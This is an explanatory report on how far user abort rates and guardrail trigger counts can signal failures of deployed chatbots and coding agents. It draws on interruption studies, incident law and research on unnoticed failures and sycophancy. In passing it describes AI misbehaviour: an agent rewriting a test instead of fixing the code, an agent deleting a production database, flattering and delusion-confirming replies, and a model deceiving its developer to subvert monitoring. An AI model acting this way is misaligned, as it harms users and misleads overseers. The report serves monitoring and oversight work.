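# User abort rates and guardrail trigger counts as signals of AI incidents

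## User aborts, guardrail triggers and the use of counts as alarms

Companies that run AI chatbots and coding agents log events such as a user stopping a response before it finishes or a safety filter blocking one. These events are easy to count, and operators often read a sudden rise as a warning that the model has gone wrong. If a count doubles overnight, the model may have failed, but a redesigned stop button, a stricter filter or a wave of new customers could also have caused the increase. Even if both counts stay flat for a month, the model may be failing in ways that no user interrupts and no filter matches. How far an operator can rely on either count depends on exactly what it records.

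An incident is a failure of a deployed AI system that causes harm or could have caused it. For example, it is an incident if a coding agent deletes a customer's database, or if it tries to but hits a permission error, because only luck prevented the loss.

A user abort occurs when a user stops the system before it finishes, for example by pressing stop halfway through a chatbot's answer, interrupting a coding agent, or taking over a task and finishing it by hand. The abort rate is the share of turns that users abort, where a turn is one request and the work the system does in response. If users abort 30 out of 1,000 turns, the abort rate is 3%.

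A guardrail is a filter outside the model that checks inputs, outputs or actions and can block them. A bank's chatbot might have one that scans every draft answer for account numbers, and a coding agent might have one that holds back any command to erase a disk. A guardrail trigger is one instance of a guardrail blocking, changing or flagging something. The "guardrail metrics" of A/B testing, the live comparison of two versions of a product, are unrelated. They are quantities, such as page loading time, that must not get worse while the team tries to improve something else.

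Both counts are proxies, which people measure because the thing they care about is hard to measure. For example, an operator who wants to know how often a coding agent damages code can measure how often developers press stop.

A few ratios describe how well a proxy picks out failures. Suppose a bank's chatbot gives 10,000 answers in a day, 100 of which reveal another customer's data, and the guardrail fires on 500 answers, 80 of which are real leaks. The base rate, the share of all answers that have the problem, is 1%. The guardrail's precision, the share of triggers that correspond to a real problem, is 80 in 500, or 16%. Its recall, the share of real problems that produce a trigger, is 80 in 100, or 80%. Its false positive rate, the share of harmless answers that it flags, is 420 in 9,900, or about 4%. The operator's dashboard shows only the 500 triggers, and it would show the same count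 if all 500 had been false alarms.

### From an event to an alarm

A developer asks a coding agent to repair a program that fails a test, but the agent starts rewriting the test instead, so the developer presses stop. The software logs this. The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), an industry group, lists fields that such records should contain in its *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025), including the time, the user's identity, the prompt and output text, the model version, the tools the agent called and a session number. None of these fields records the developer's reason for stopping, and [people stop a system for many reasons](#) unrelated to failure.

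A program then adds the entry to an hourly count, which also includes aborts by users who noticed a typing mistake in their own request. Dividing the count by the number of turns gives a rate. Another program compares the rate with a threshold, which the operator has usually derived from a baseline such as the average of recent weeks. An alarm is a rule that calls for human attention when the rate crosses the threshold. An investigator opens the sessions behind the number only after the alarm goes off, and then finds out what the agent did. CoSAI places this check at the start of triage, where staff confirm whether odd behaviour is a security incident before they estimate its extent and give it a priority.

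For a guardrail, the chain begins with the filter's decision. A classifier might give a draft answer a risk score of 0.83 and block it because the operator set the cut-off at 0.8. The rest of the chain is the same, and again only the last step provides evidence of a failure.

CoSAI's list of things to record somewhat blurs the distinction between guardrail triggers and incidents. It puts "guardrail events" under AI incident findings, next to data poisoning and unauthorised use, as grounds for starting an incident response. Guardrail events are a sensible reason to investigate, but counting them as incidents would be misleading, since a guardrail that blocks an attack has worked as intended. Under the framework, investigators should also check whether an attacker got past the guardrails, and a successful bypass may produce no trigger to count.

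Operators accept these weaknesses because the counts are quick and easy to collect. The log already exists, the number is available within minutes, and it covers all traffic, whereas human reviewers could read only a sample. Checking whether answers were right takes far more work. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes a shortage of reliable answer keys for live systems and cites research that found such labels were often late, costly or missing. Aborts are also recorded without users having to fill in a form. Surveys do require this, which biases their results, because people tend to ignore automated requests for feedback unless they are unhappy, according to one expert who spoke to NIST.

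### Goodhart's law

A number that is always on the dashboard easily becomes a target for someone to bring down. Charles Goodhart, then an adviser at the Bank of England, warned in a 1975 paper on British monetary policy that any observed statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for ..." (quoted in Central Banking). The more familiar wording, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", comes from Strathern's *‘Improving ratings’* (1997), an anthropologist's comment on audit in British universities.

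*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms behind the law. In its basic model, a decision-maker has a goal G but cannot act on it directly, so they keep whatever scores above a threshold on a metric M. For the operator of an AI system, G might be avoiding incidents and M might be a low abort rate.

In the regressional variant, the metric M equals the goal G plus random noise N, so selecting for a high M also selects for lucky noise. Suppose an operator tries twenty versions of a chatbot's standing instructions and keeps the one with the fewest aborts. Part of that version's lead is luck, perhaps an unusually patient group of users. If goal and noise are independent and normally distributed, with variances σ²(G) and σ²(N), the expected share of the lead over the average that is real is σ²(G) / (σ²(G) + σ²(N)). With equal variances,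 half the apparent improvement is noise on average. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a work on the theory of AI agents, describes this as seemingly the easiest variant to beat, because Bayes' rule supplies the correction. However, the correction does not make the metric more exact, and Manheim and Garrabrant regard some divergence at the extremes as unavoidable.

The extremal variant arises when selection pushes the metric outside the range where it used to work. Suppose that fewer aborts went with fewer failures while abort rates lay between 2% and 6%. The operator then searches for the setup with the lowest rate and finds one at 0.1%, but its agents run overnight, when nobody is there to press stop. This problem is harder to foresee than noise because the data from ordinary weeks show no sign of it.

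Causal Goodhart effects come from the decision-maker's own intervention. If an operator raises a guardrail's cut-off from 0.8 to 0.9, the guardrail will probably trigger less often, but the model will still produce the same harmful drafts and more of them will reach users. Manheim and Garrabrant compare this to a teacher changing grades, which doesn't improve learning.

In the adversarial variant, somebody else with different goals acts on the metric. For example, a product team whose bonus depends on a low trigger count could send its riskiest requests through a connection without a guardrail. This would lower the count but leave the company less protected.

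Such pressure may only waste effort, or it may do damage. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) call the law weak when over-optimising the measure is useless for the true goal and strong when it is harmful. They prove that which case applies depends on the tail of the distribution of the gap between measure and goal. Long tails, in which very large gaps are not extremely rare, make the harmful case more likely. This is a concern for agents with wide permissions, since one uninterrupted session that destroys a database can do more harm than thousands of small annoyances that users stopped.

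Goodhart's law applies only to measures that once tracked the outcome of interest, and some proxies never did. If a chatbot invents a court ruling and the user believes it, the user has no reason to press stop, so the abort rate has missed such failures since the operator began logging it. Dropping the target might restore a count that became less reliable under pressure, but it will not improve one that was weak from the start. To tell the two apart, an operator needs sessions that experts reviewed before anyone had a stake in the number. If aborts did not track failures in those sessions, incentives are not the explanation.

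### Current practice and the legal definition of an incident

There is no agreed standard for using user aborts or guardrail triggers as alarms. Rao and colleagues drew on three workshops in 2025 and a review of 87 papers, and sorted monitoring into six categories: functionality, operations, human factors, security, compliance and large-scale impacts. User aborts would fit best under human factors and guardrail triggers under security. Workshop participants found it unclear what to measure and what an organisation should do once it detects an anomaly. They asked for performance baselines and for thresholds that would set off a review, both of which are needed to turn a count into an alarm. They thought that operators make too little use of the usage data they already collect. They also named Goodhart's law and the streetlight effect, the habit of searching where data are easy to get, as major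 difficulties. The report summarises expert opinion from workshop notes and literature, and does not test how well any particular count works.

Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, examined the public safety and security frameworks of eleven AI developers. Six explicitly describe monitoring model outputs, while the other five make commitments too vague to show what they do. Six describe channels for reporting problems, and about half set out a dedicated process for responding to incidents. The survey's summaries mention misuse classifiers, logs and, at xAI, alerts when a measurement crosses a threshold, but they don't mention a user abort rate for any company. Companies may well track one internally, since the survey covers only what they publish.

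Sidhu and colleagues also cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of production incidents, so automated signals evidently need to be supplemented by other sources. They propose guidelines under which operators write down how many false positives and false negatives they will tolerate, and recalibrate thresholds regularly and after every model update or change to a safety filter. Recalibrating after a filter change matters a good deal for trigger counts, because a new filter can change the count while the model stays the same.

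Neither the EU AI Act nor California's SB 53 (2025) makes a number of user aborts or guardrail triggers a ground for reporting an incident. Because both laws define incidents by harm or dangerous conduct, an operator may have nothing to report when its abort rate triples, yet may have to report a single session that no user stopped and no guardrail flagged. The EU AI Act's definition of a "serious incident", quoted by DLA Piper (2025), covers a malfunction that leads directly or indirectly to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. *Article 73* of the Act gives providers of high-risk systems at most 15 days to report after they become aware of such an incident, 10 days for a death and two for the disruption of infrastructure. Hunton's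 *European Commission Opens Consultation on EU AI Act Serious Incident Guidance* reports that the Commission's draft guidance lists system downtime and significant drops in accuracy as possible malfunctions, but one of the four harms must still follow. SB 53, whose text the policy database AGORA reproduces, defines a "critical safety incident" for the most computationally intensive models. Three of its four grounds require actual harm: death or injury after someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, harm from a catastrophic risk, and death or injury from loss of control. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit this, in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. Developers have 15 days to report, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

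## Why users stop an AI system, and what the abort rate measures

*Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic's study of how people use its coding agent, Claude Code, provides detailed data on why users stop the agent. The researchers sampled 500,000 user interruptions. Privacy constraints kept them from reading the sessions, so they had the company's model, Claude, infer the reason for each interruption from its context and group similar reasons together. They then merged some closely related groups by hand.

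Users most often interrupted Claude to supply missing technical context or a correction, which accounted for 32% of interruptions. In 17%, Claude was slow, hanging or doing too much. In 7%, the user had received enough help to carry on alone, and in another 7%, the user wanted to do the next step personally, such as testing or deploying the code. Users changed the requirements in 5%. These reasons cover 68% of interruptions, and Anthropic did not publish the rest.

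At least 19% of the interruptions therefore came from people who had enough help, wanted to take over or had changed their minds, none of which implies that the agent did anything wrong. The 32% is harder to interpret because it includes both a developer who stops the agent to mention a forgotten detail, such as the project's use of an old database, and one who stops it for editing the wrong file. The 17% is also ambiguous, since an agent can hang because the servers are overloaded or because it keeps repeating a step that doesn't work. Claude inferred the reasons for its own interruptions, and nobody asked the users, so it could have attributed some of its mistakes to missing context.

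Users stop other AI systems for a similar mixture of reasons. In *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents* (Huq, Wang and colleagues, 2026), 20 people each carried out 20 tasks with an agent that operates websites. They stepped in to correct errors and break loops, but also to state preferences they had never mentioned, such as a brand of toothpaste. Some stopped the agent before it had made any mistake, because an earlier attempt at the task had gone wrong. *When Users Change Their Mind* (2026) describes a test for web agents in which a simulated user interrupts partway through a task with a new message reflecting a change in what they want. *Interactions with Generative Information Retrieval Systems* (2024) points out that people who use AI for search may leave once they have their answer, without giving positive feedback.

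### Experienced users interrupt more often

People who had used Claude Code for around 10 sessions interrupted it in 5% of turns, while more experienced users did so in about 9%. The share of sessions in which users let it act without approving each step also rose with experience, from roughly 20% among people with fewer than 50 sessions to over 40% by 750 sessions.

Anthropic attributes both trends to a change in how users supervise the agent. By default, Claude Code asks for permission before each action, so a new user can refuse a bad step and seldom needs to interrupt. An experienced user lets the agent run and steps in when something goes wrong. If this is right, the higher abort rate does not indicate a worse agent. Anthropic also mentions that experienced users may take on harder tasks. People who reach 750 sessions may also have been unusual from the start, because those who disliked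 the tool had already left.

Among Anthropic's own staff, the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while Claude's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. Shorter sessions alone could explain the fall, although operators would like to read a falling abort rate as a sign of better results. The figure is per session, not per turn. If every intervention were an interruption, a constant rate of 9% per turn would produce 5.4 interventions in a 60-turn session and 3.3 in a 37-turn session.

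All of this comes from one company's product, used overwhelmingly for software engineering, in late 2025 and early 2026. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) provides an outside comparison, using coding sessions from open-source developers who had agreed to publish their logs. Users interrupted Claude Code in 4.5% of turns. That rate stayed roughly stable from January to September 2026, even though the share of sessions in which agents wrote more than 99% of the committed code rose from under 20% to over 50%. The 4.5% probably leaves out some of the worst sessions, because a developer who throws away all of the agent's work never commits the log.

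### A formula for the abort rate

A simple model separates aborts that follow a failure from all the others. Let b be the chance that a user aborts a turn for some reason other than a failure, and f the chance that the system fails during the turn. Let n be the chance that the user notices a failure, and s the chance that a user who notices it stops the system before it finishes. The abort rate A is then

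A = b + f·n·s·(1 − b)

The product f·n·s is the chance that a failure occurs and the user notices it and presses stop. The factor (1 − b) prevents double counting, since a user can abort a turn only once. The formula simplifies by treating the two kinds of abort as independent. For example, an agent stuck in a loop is both failing and making the user impatient.

Suppose a chatbot has an abort rate of 6%, and an update introduces a new failure in 1% of turns. Half of the affected users notice, and 40% of those press stop, so n·s = 0.2. The update raises the abort rate by 0.01 × 0.2 × 0.94 = 0.00188, from 6% to about 6.19%. With 100,000 turns a day, the operator would have 1,000 new failures but only 188 extra aborts on top of the usual 6,000. Whether the operator could distinguish this rise from [random variation](#) depends on the volume of traffic.

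Even n·s = 0.2 may be too high for coding agents. Baumann and colleagues also counted "pushback", meaning messages sent after a turn ends in which the user corrects or rejects the agent's work or reports that it failed. Users pushed back on about 46% of prompts and either interrupted or pushed back on 50.2%, so only about one visible reaction in eleven was a stop. If all these reactions were responses to failures, s would be about 0.09, and the new failure would add less than 0.1 points even if every user noticed it. This estimate is rough because pushback includes users who changed their requirements, and the model that labelled it agreed with human judges on 79% of test prompts. The value of n is harder to estimate, since [failures that nobody notices](#) leave no reaction.

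A change in who uses the product can easily have a larger effect. Suppose new users abort 5% of turns and experienced users 9%, as at Anthropic, and the model never changes. If 80% of turns come from new users, the overall rate is 0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 9% = 5.8%. Some months later, many of these users have become experienced, each group accounts for half of the turns, and the rate is 7.0%. This 1.2-point rise is more than six times the rise from the new failure. An update would have to introduce failures in about 6.4% of turns to match it, again with n·s = 0.2.

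Rapid growth can lower the overall abort rate, because new users stop the system less often than experienced users do. Claude Code's user base doubled between January and mid-February 2026. If a product's traffic were split evenly between new and experienced users and then doubled through new users alone, new users would account for 75% of turns and the abort rate would fall from 7% to 6%. An operator who saw only the total might credit the latest model update for the drop, or miss a real failure because the new users had offset the rise in aborts.

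### What moves each term when the model stays the same

Waiting time affects how often users abort. Overloaded servers slow every answer, so more users give up. Longer tasks also lead to more aborts, because users have more time to lose patience or think of something else. If a user has a 2% chance of pressing stop in any given minute, they will abort 2% of one-minute turns and about 18% of ten-minute turns.

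The interface also affects b. Claude Code has a planning mode, in which the agent presents a plan before it changes any code. In Baumann and colleagues' data, the step that ends planning made up 0.1% of the agent's actions but was the last action in 14.7% of interrupted turns. Users evidently read the plan and decided to redirect the agent. A company that adds a planning step can expect more aborts at that point, and many of them will be a sign that the step is useful.

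The interface also changes s, because it may give users who notice a mistake other ways to respond. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, used to hold back messages that users sent during a run. According to *Make steer stable by default*, a developers' note on the change, pressing Enter now sends the message immediately, while the agent is still working. A user who sees the agent editing the wrong file can correct it without stopping it, so the same failure should lead to fewer aborts. The release notes in GitClear's *Codex* (2026) show that the change became the default on 5 February 2026, in a release that also introduced a new model, GPT-5.3-Codex. If aborts fell after that date, comparing the weeks before and after could not show whether the model or the interface change was responsible.

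Users also differ in whether they think correction works. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers, mostly at Microsoft. One had found that an agent does not get back on track when redirected, and so preferred to stop it, rewrite the request and start again. The value of s is high for this developer and close to zero for a colleague who types a correction and lets the agent continue.

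The failure rate f depends on the task as well as on the model. Anthropic found that users interrupted more often as their goals became more complex, and Baumann and colleagues found more interruptions when users asked for code to be written than when they asked for explanations or tests. In the experiment by Huq and colleagues, the same people worked with the same agent on ten set tasks and ten of their own choosing. They took over for an average of 1.6 out of 8.7 steps on the set tasks and 0.9 out of 7.0 on the tasks they chose. The time of year can also affect f by changing what people work on. Anthropic suspects that its users moved from hobby projects to more tightly defined work after the winter holidays.

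Differences between users can affect every term at once. Huq and colleagues sorted their participants into four groups by how they intervened. Hands-off users rarely intervened, while hands-on users intervened often and passed control back and forth. Collaborative users made short, early corrections and then returned control to the agent. A fourth group intervened rarely and late, but then usually finished the task themselves. If a company sells its agent to a new customer whose staff are mostly hands-off, its abort rate will fall even if the agent hasn't improved.

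### Unattended and parallel agents

A user can stop a failing agent only if they are watching it. Dhanorkar and colleagues found that the developers they studied rarely followed an agent's work as it happened and mostly reviewed the code afterwards, when it was too late to abort. They suggest this was partly because the developers split their work into small tasks that agents finish quickly.

Pu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave*, found more watching among 12 people who use agents daily. Ten said they often watched to catch errors, and one had stopped a run after seeing the agent look in the wrong folder. But participants mostly found the agent's running log illegible, and 11 said they switched to other work while they waited. Both studies are small and recruited mainly or entirely from a single large technology company, so they cannot give a value for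 n, but they do show that n depends heavily on working habits.

Running several agents at once makes watching harder still. *ParallelPilot* (Long, Shi and colleagues, 2026) interviewed 14 developers and researchers who regularly work this way. On average, they spent about 45% of their coding time with several sessions open, most often three. They most consistently missed errors and requests for clarification, which needed an immediate response, and one participant described returning to a session and finding it stuck. Participants were recruited for their experience with parallel work, so the 45% figure is not typical of developers in general.

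When an agent runs on a schedule at night, n is zero while it runs. The other aborts disappear too, because nobody is there to lose patience or change their mind, so A falls to zero however often the agent fails. If a company with an abort rate of 6% moves half of its turns to overnight jobs, its measured abort rate falls to 3%, although the agent fails as often as before. Safety drivers in [self-driving tests](#), by contrast, are in the car to watch the road.

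Anthropic's data suggest that such blind spots are largest for difficult work. Humans had some involvement in 87% of the actions that agents took through its public API on the simplest tasks, compared with 67% on highly complex ones. Claude made these estimates and sometimes saw human involvement where there was none, so the true shares are probably lower. The longest turns are also getting longer. The top 0.1% of Claude Code turns by length lasted at least about 25 minutes in late September 2025 and more than 45 minutes in early January 2026. Few people will watch for that long, and an abort rate per turn counts such a turn the same as a 20-second answer.

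### Recording the reason and splitting the rate

The most direct remedy is to record why the user stopped. When someone presses stop, the product could offer a few one-click reasons, such as "it did something wrong", "too slow", "I have what I need" and "I want to change my request", and the operator would count each separately. This would split Anthropic's 32% group into agents' mistakes and users' omissions, a distinction that matters a lot when looking for incidents.

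It would also make new failures easier to see. Suppose the abort rate is 6%, corrections make up 32% of aborts (1.92 percentage points), and a new failure adds 0.19 points, all of them corrections. The total abort rate would rise by 3%, but the number of corrections would rise by 10%.

Not everyone will answer the question, and as with surveys, those who do are likely to be the unhappy users. The share of answers that report a mistake would then overstate the share of aborts caused by mistakes. Operators can limit this problem by counting unanswered stops as a separate category and watching whether its size changes. The question also has to be easy to ignore, because the people Pu and colleagues interviewed disliked anything that demanded their attention while they worked.

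Users often give their reason for stopping the system in their next message. In one session collected by Baumann and colleagues, a user asked an agent to update a project's README file (its introductory document), but the agent began running installation commands. The user interrupted it and repeated the original request word for word. A model could classify such messages at scale, as Claude did for Anthropic, if people check a sample of its labels.

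According to Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code, the software records whether a user rejected a proposed edit or aborted at that point, but the listed codes do not give the reason for an abort. Claude Code can also label each count with the software version and how the session was launched. The launch label would help separate people typing at a terminal from programs that start the agent automatically. Both labels are off by default in the exported counts, so an operator has to turn them on in advance.

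With such labels, the operator can calculate separate rates for new and experienced users, for different kinds of task and for each version of the interface. In the earlier example, the total rose from 5.8% to 7.0% while the rates for the two groups stayed at 5% and 9%, so charting the groups separately would have shown that only the mix had changed. The new failure would have raised both lines, to about 5.19% and 9.18%. For a single number, the operator can combine the group rates using fixed weights, such as the original 80% and 20%, so that a change in the mix alone leaves the result at 5.8%. The operator should leave out unattended runs, because counting turns that nobody could have stopped lowers the rate.

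Each split leaves fewer turns in each group and makes the rates noisier, so it is better to split by a few labels that matter than by every label available. Splitting by version also can't separate two changes that arrive together, as the new model and the new Enter key did in Codex. To separate their effects, the operator has to give some users the new interface with the old model for a while and compare them with users who have both changes.

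## Failures that users do not notice or do not mind

An abort rate can register a failure only if the user notices it. *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions* (Potts and Sudhof, 2026) examines how often users give any sign of noticing, using 100,000 English conversations from WildChat. These public chats come from people who used ChatGPT for free between April 2023 and May 2024 in return for letting researchers publish their conversations without their names. Language models labelled 63% of the conversations as containing some kind of failure. Of these, 79% had only invisible failures, meaning that the user gave no overt sign of a problem. Another 12% had only visible failures, which the user reacted to, for example by correcting the model, complaining or repeating the request. The other 9% had both kinds.

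To an operator who sees only the user's behaviour, these invisible failures look unnoticed, although some users probably did notice and said nothing.

The shares don't estimate how often users press stop, because the signs of a visible failure are mostly things users write. Someone who stopped a bad answer and left would probably count as having shown no reaction. A user who complained after the answer had finished would count as having reacted, without adding to the abort rate. If about one reaction in eleven was a stop, as in Baumann and colleagues' coding sessions, the failure would have led to an abort in only about 2% of the failed conversations.

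### Common kinds of unnoticed failure

Potts and Sudhof sorted these failures into eight types, three of which are by far the most common. In a "walkaway", the user leaves without getting what they came for and doesn't say so. In a "silent mismatch", the model's answer serves a different goal from the user's, but is plausible enough that the user doesn't object. For example, someone who wants to know whether they can cancel a contract might ask for a summary of it and get an accurate one that leaves out the cancellation clause.

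In a "confidence trap", the model gives a wrong answer with complete certainty and the user accepts it. For example, a chatbot might tell a tenant that landlords must give two weeks' notice and cite a law that doesn't exist. If the tenant says thank you and leaves, the log looks the same as it would after a correct answer.

Unnoticed misunderstandings are common, partly because models seldom check what the user means. *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding* analyzed three sets of conversation logs, including WildChat, and found that language models were a third as likely as people to ask for clarification.

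Some of the rarer types of failure occur only in longer conversations. In a "death spiral", the model keeps producing nearly the same output no matter how often the user corrects it. These users know something is wrong, so they may well press stop.

Among the ten most common conversation subjects, visible failures were most over-represented in software development, where mistakes are easy to check and many users are experts. Silent mismatches were most over-represented in creative writing, and confidence traps in subjects that involve factual knowledge. An abort rate therefore probably tracks failures better for a coding agent than for a chatbot that drafts letters or answers legal questions.

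### How well the figures hold up

In 63% of the conversations (coincidentally also the failure rate), the user wrote only one message. These users had no chance to respond to the answer in writing, so almost any failure there would count as invisible. When Potts and Sudhof looked only at longer conversations, the invisible share fell from 79% to about 50%. The lower figure is the better estimate of how often users stay silent when they have a chance to object.

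The models in WildChat, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, are also long out of date, so Potts and Sudhof took 2,000 of the single-message conversations and had four newer models answer the same prompts: GPT-4.1, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6. The original answers failed in 41.7% of cases, and the newer models failed in less than 10%. Most of the remaining failures were still invisible, but this is weak evidence because no user read the new answers. The evidence for the lower failure rate is more convincing, although the prompts date from 2023 and 2024 and people now ask for harder things.

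A larger problem is that when a user simply leaves, it is hard to tell whether the conversation failed, because people also leave when they have what they need. Potts and Sudhof had Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 independently label 10,000 conversations. Working from the transcripts, the models agreed on whether a conversation was a walkaway only 49% of the time. Their Cohen's kappa was 0.16, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement.

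Potts and Sudhof then had three models tag each conversation with signals such as "user expresses frustration" or "factual error", and gave the two labelling models only a short summary of these tags. Agreement on walkaways rose to 91% and kappa to 0.81. However, because both labelling models read the same summary, wrong tags could lead them to agree on a wrong label. The scores also measure how well the models agree with each other, not with people.

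The models labelled 49,368 conversations as invisible failures, 7,632 as visible and 5,557 as mixed. Suppose half of the invisible failures were labelled that way only because the user left without explanation, and those users were in fact satisfied. The share of conversations with a failure would then fall from 63% to 38%, and the invisible share of failures from 79% to 65%. The invisible share would fall to half only if 73% of the invisible failures were reclassified as successes. The total failure rate is therefore quite sensitive to how unexplained departures are labelled. The finding that most failures drew no reaction is less sensitive, at least for a collection in which most users wrote only once.

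A follow-up study, *A paradox of AI fluency* (Potts and Sudhof, 2026), revealed another weakness in the total. Of the 27,000 WildChat conversations it sampled, 4,335, all from before October 2024, used variations of a single template for getting ChatGPT to write prompts for the image generator Midjourney. The template went viral in 2023 and seems to have worked badly with the models of the time. The first study covered much of the same period, so this template may account for a good part of its failures.

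### Less skilled users react less often

In the follow-up study, Potts and Sudhof asked whether people who are good at using AI have different failures from people who are not. Their sample contained 1,000 conversations for each month from May 2023 to July 2025. Claude Sonnet 4.5 rated the user's fluency in each conversation on a four-level scale, based on habits such as refining a request over several turns. For their main results, they removed the Midjourney conversations and a group that apparently came from a bot in a gaming chat, which left about 21,000 conversations.

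Among the least fluent users, 24% of conversations contained a failure, and 85.6% of those failures were invisible. Among the most fluent, 64% of conversations contained a failure, but only 22.1% of those failures were invisible. The fluent users failed more often partly because they attempted harder tasks, and they also succeeded at harder tasks than the others.

Multiplying these figures shows that the least fluent users reacted to a failure in about 3.5% of their conversations (24% × 14.4%), and the most fluent in about 50% (64% × 77.9%). The least fluent users had a wholly unnoticed failure in about 21% of their conversations, compared with 14% for the most fluent. An operator who counted only reactions would miss these failures and conclude that the AI served the least fluent users far better.

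Part of this contrast is built into the labels. Questioning an answer counts as a sign of fluency and passively accepting one counts against it, so users who react to failures are more likely to be rated fluent. Fluency still predicted visible failures in a regression that controlled for conversation length, task difficulty and the number of fluent habits, but the labels still make the result partly circular. The study is stronger evidence that some users push back and others don't than that teaching people to use AI would help them notice more failures.

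The first of these is the one that matters for monitoring. If the same fraction of reactions were stops in both groups, failures would cause about fourteen times as many aborts among the most fluent users as among the least fluent. In Anthropic's figures for Claude Code, newer users also interrupted less often than experienced ones. Abort rates can therefore be lowest among the people who most need protection. A company that offers the same chatbot to software engineers and to the general public might see few aborts among the public and move its reviewers to the engineers, when it should move them to the public.

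Users of agents may also notice a failure too late to stop it. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu et al., 2026) analysed 695 publicly documented incidents and concluded that what people can see, stop or undo depends on how an agent is deployed as well as on the model. In one case, a coding agent deleted a company's production database, and the founder learned of it only after the deletion was complete. In others, the harm reached people who had never used the agent and had no stop button.

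### Failures that users like

Users sometimes don't notice a failure and are even pleased with the response. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) searched 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, from one week in December 2025 for "disempowerment potential". A conversation has this potential if it could distort the user's beliefs about reality, replace the user's moral judgement with the model's, or lead the user to hand over personal decisions. In one group of severe cases, users presented everyday events as proof that relatives or intelligence services were persecuting them, and Claude replied with words such as "CONFIRMED".

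Severe potential for distorted beliefs appeared in 0.076% of conversations. At that rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have 76,000 such conversations daily, but they would be too rare to show up in its abort rate. If the normal abort rate were 6% and every user in these conversations pressed stop, the rate would rise only to about 6.07%.

These users seem to like the responses they get. Sharma and colleagues took a second sample of more than 500,000 interactions, from late 2024 to late 2025, that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down. Interactions with moderate or severe disempowerment potential received a higher share of thumbs up than the average interaction, for all three kinds.

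The ratings were more mixed in conversations with signs that the harm had actually happened. Approval was still above average when users had come to believe something false, but well below average when they had acted against their own values or adopted a moral judgement that was not really theirs. Sharma and colleagues attribute the difference to regret, which was often the sign used to identify these last two harms. Some users, for example, sent a partner or relative a message that Claude had drafted and later wrote things like "it wasn't me", while users who still held a false belief had no reason to regret it.

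The abort rate does not capture later regret, because Claude has long finished writing a message by the time a user wishes they had not sent it. Many people who regret something will also never return to the conversation to say so, which is why Sharma and colleagues regard their counts of actual harm as a lower bound.

This evidence is limited because only some users rate conversations, and each rating covers the whole conversation. The data also can't show how the same person would have rated a more careful answer. Someone who goes to a chatbot for confirmation may often give a thumbs up whatever it replies.

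### Experiments on flattering answers

Experiments can make that comparison because they randomly assign people to different answers. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 2,405 participants on sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter users or agree with them too readily. The researchers first measured how common sycophancy is, using 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The community had judged the poster to be in the wrong in every case, but eleven AI models sided with the poster 51% of the time on average.

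In the first two experiments, 1,605 people imagined themselves in one of four such conflicts and read a reply that either approved or disapproved of what they had done. In the third, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight turns. The chatbot was a version of GPT-4o, instructed to treat the participant's actions either as reasonable and justified or as unreasonable and unjustified (Cheng et al., 2025 preprint).

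Participants in the live chats rated the approving chatbot's answers about 9% higher in quality and were 13% more inclined to use it again for similar questions. But they were worse advised by the researchers' measures, because they were 25% more convinced that they had been right and 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. The effects were larger in the imagined conflicts, where willingness to repair the relationship fell by 28% in one experiment and 21% in the other.

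Participants also had trouble recognising the flattery. They often described the approving chatbot as "objective", "fair" or "honest", and according to the preprint, they mentioned objectivity about as often as participants who had talked to the disapproving one. In the second experiment, telling participants that the reply came from a person rather than an AI made no significant difference to how far it swayed their judgement.

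The main weakness is that Cheng and colleagues compared approval with disapproval and had no neutral condition. Some of the difference in ratings may therefore come from people disliking a chatbot that criticises them rather than liking one that flatters them. In the live chats, nobody had established who was at fault in the participants' own conflicts, so the disapproving chatbot may sometimes have been the one giving bad advice. The experiments measured what people said they would do and did not record whether anyone stopped an answer early.

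Whether users enjoy flattery or resent criticism makes little difference to the abort rate. In both cases, they are more content with an answer that agrees with them, so they have less reason to press stop.

### How a failure can lower the abort rate

If nobody notices the failures, n is zero in the abort formula, A = b + f·n·s·(1 − b). The abort rate A then stays at b, the rate of aborts for other reasons, however high the failure rate f becomes. A chatbot that gives wrong legal advice in 20% of turns would have the same abort rate as one that does so in 1% if every user believed the advice.

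Flattery can even reduce b, because some of the aborts in b come from users who stop a correct answer they don't like. Someone who asks whether they were right to shout at a colleague may press stop as soon as the chatbot suggests an apology. If an update makes the chatbot agree with them instead, the answer is worse but the user no longer aborts it.

Suppose a chatbot has an abort rate of 6%, none of it due to failures, and an update makes 10% of its answers sycophantic. Users like those answers more, so their chance of aborting for other reasons falls from 6% to 4% in those turns. If 2% of users notice the flattery and 40% of those press stop, n·s is 0.008. The chance of an abort in a sycophantic turn is then 0.04 + 0.008 × 0.96, or about 4.8%, and the overall rate is 0.9 × 6% + 0.1 × 4.8%, or about 5.9%. At 100,000 turns a day, the update adds 10,000 failures a day while reducing aborts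 by about 120.

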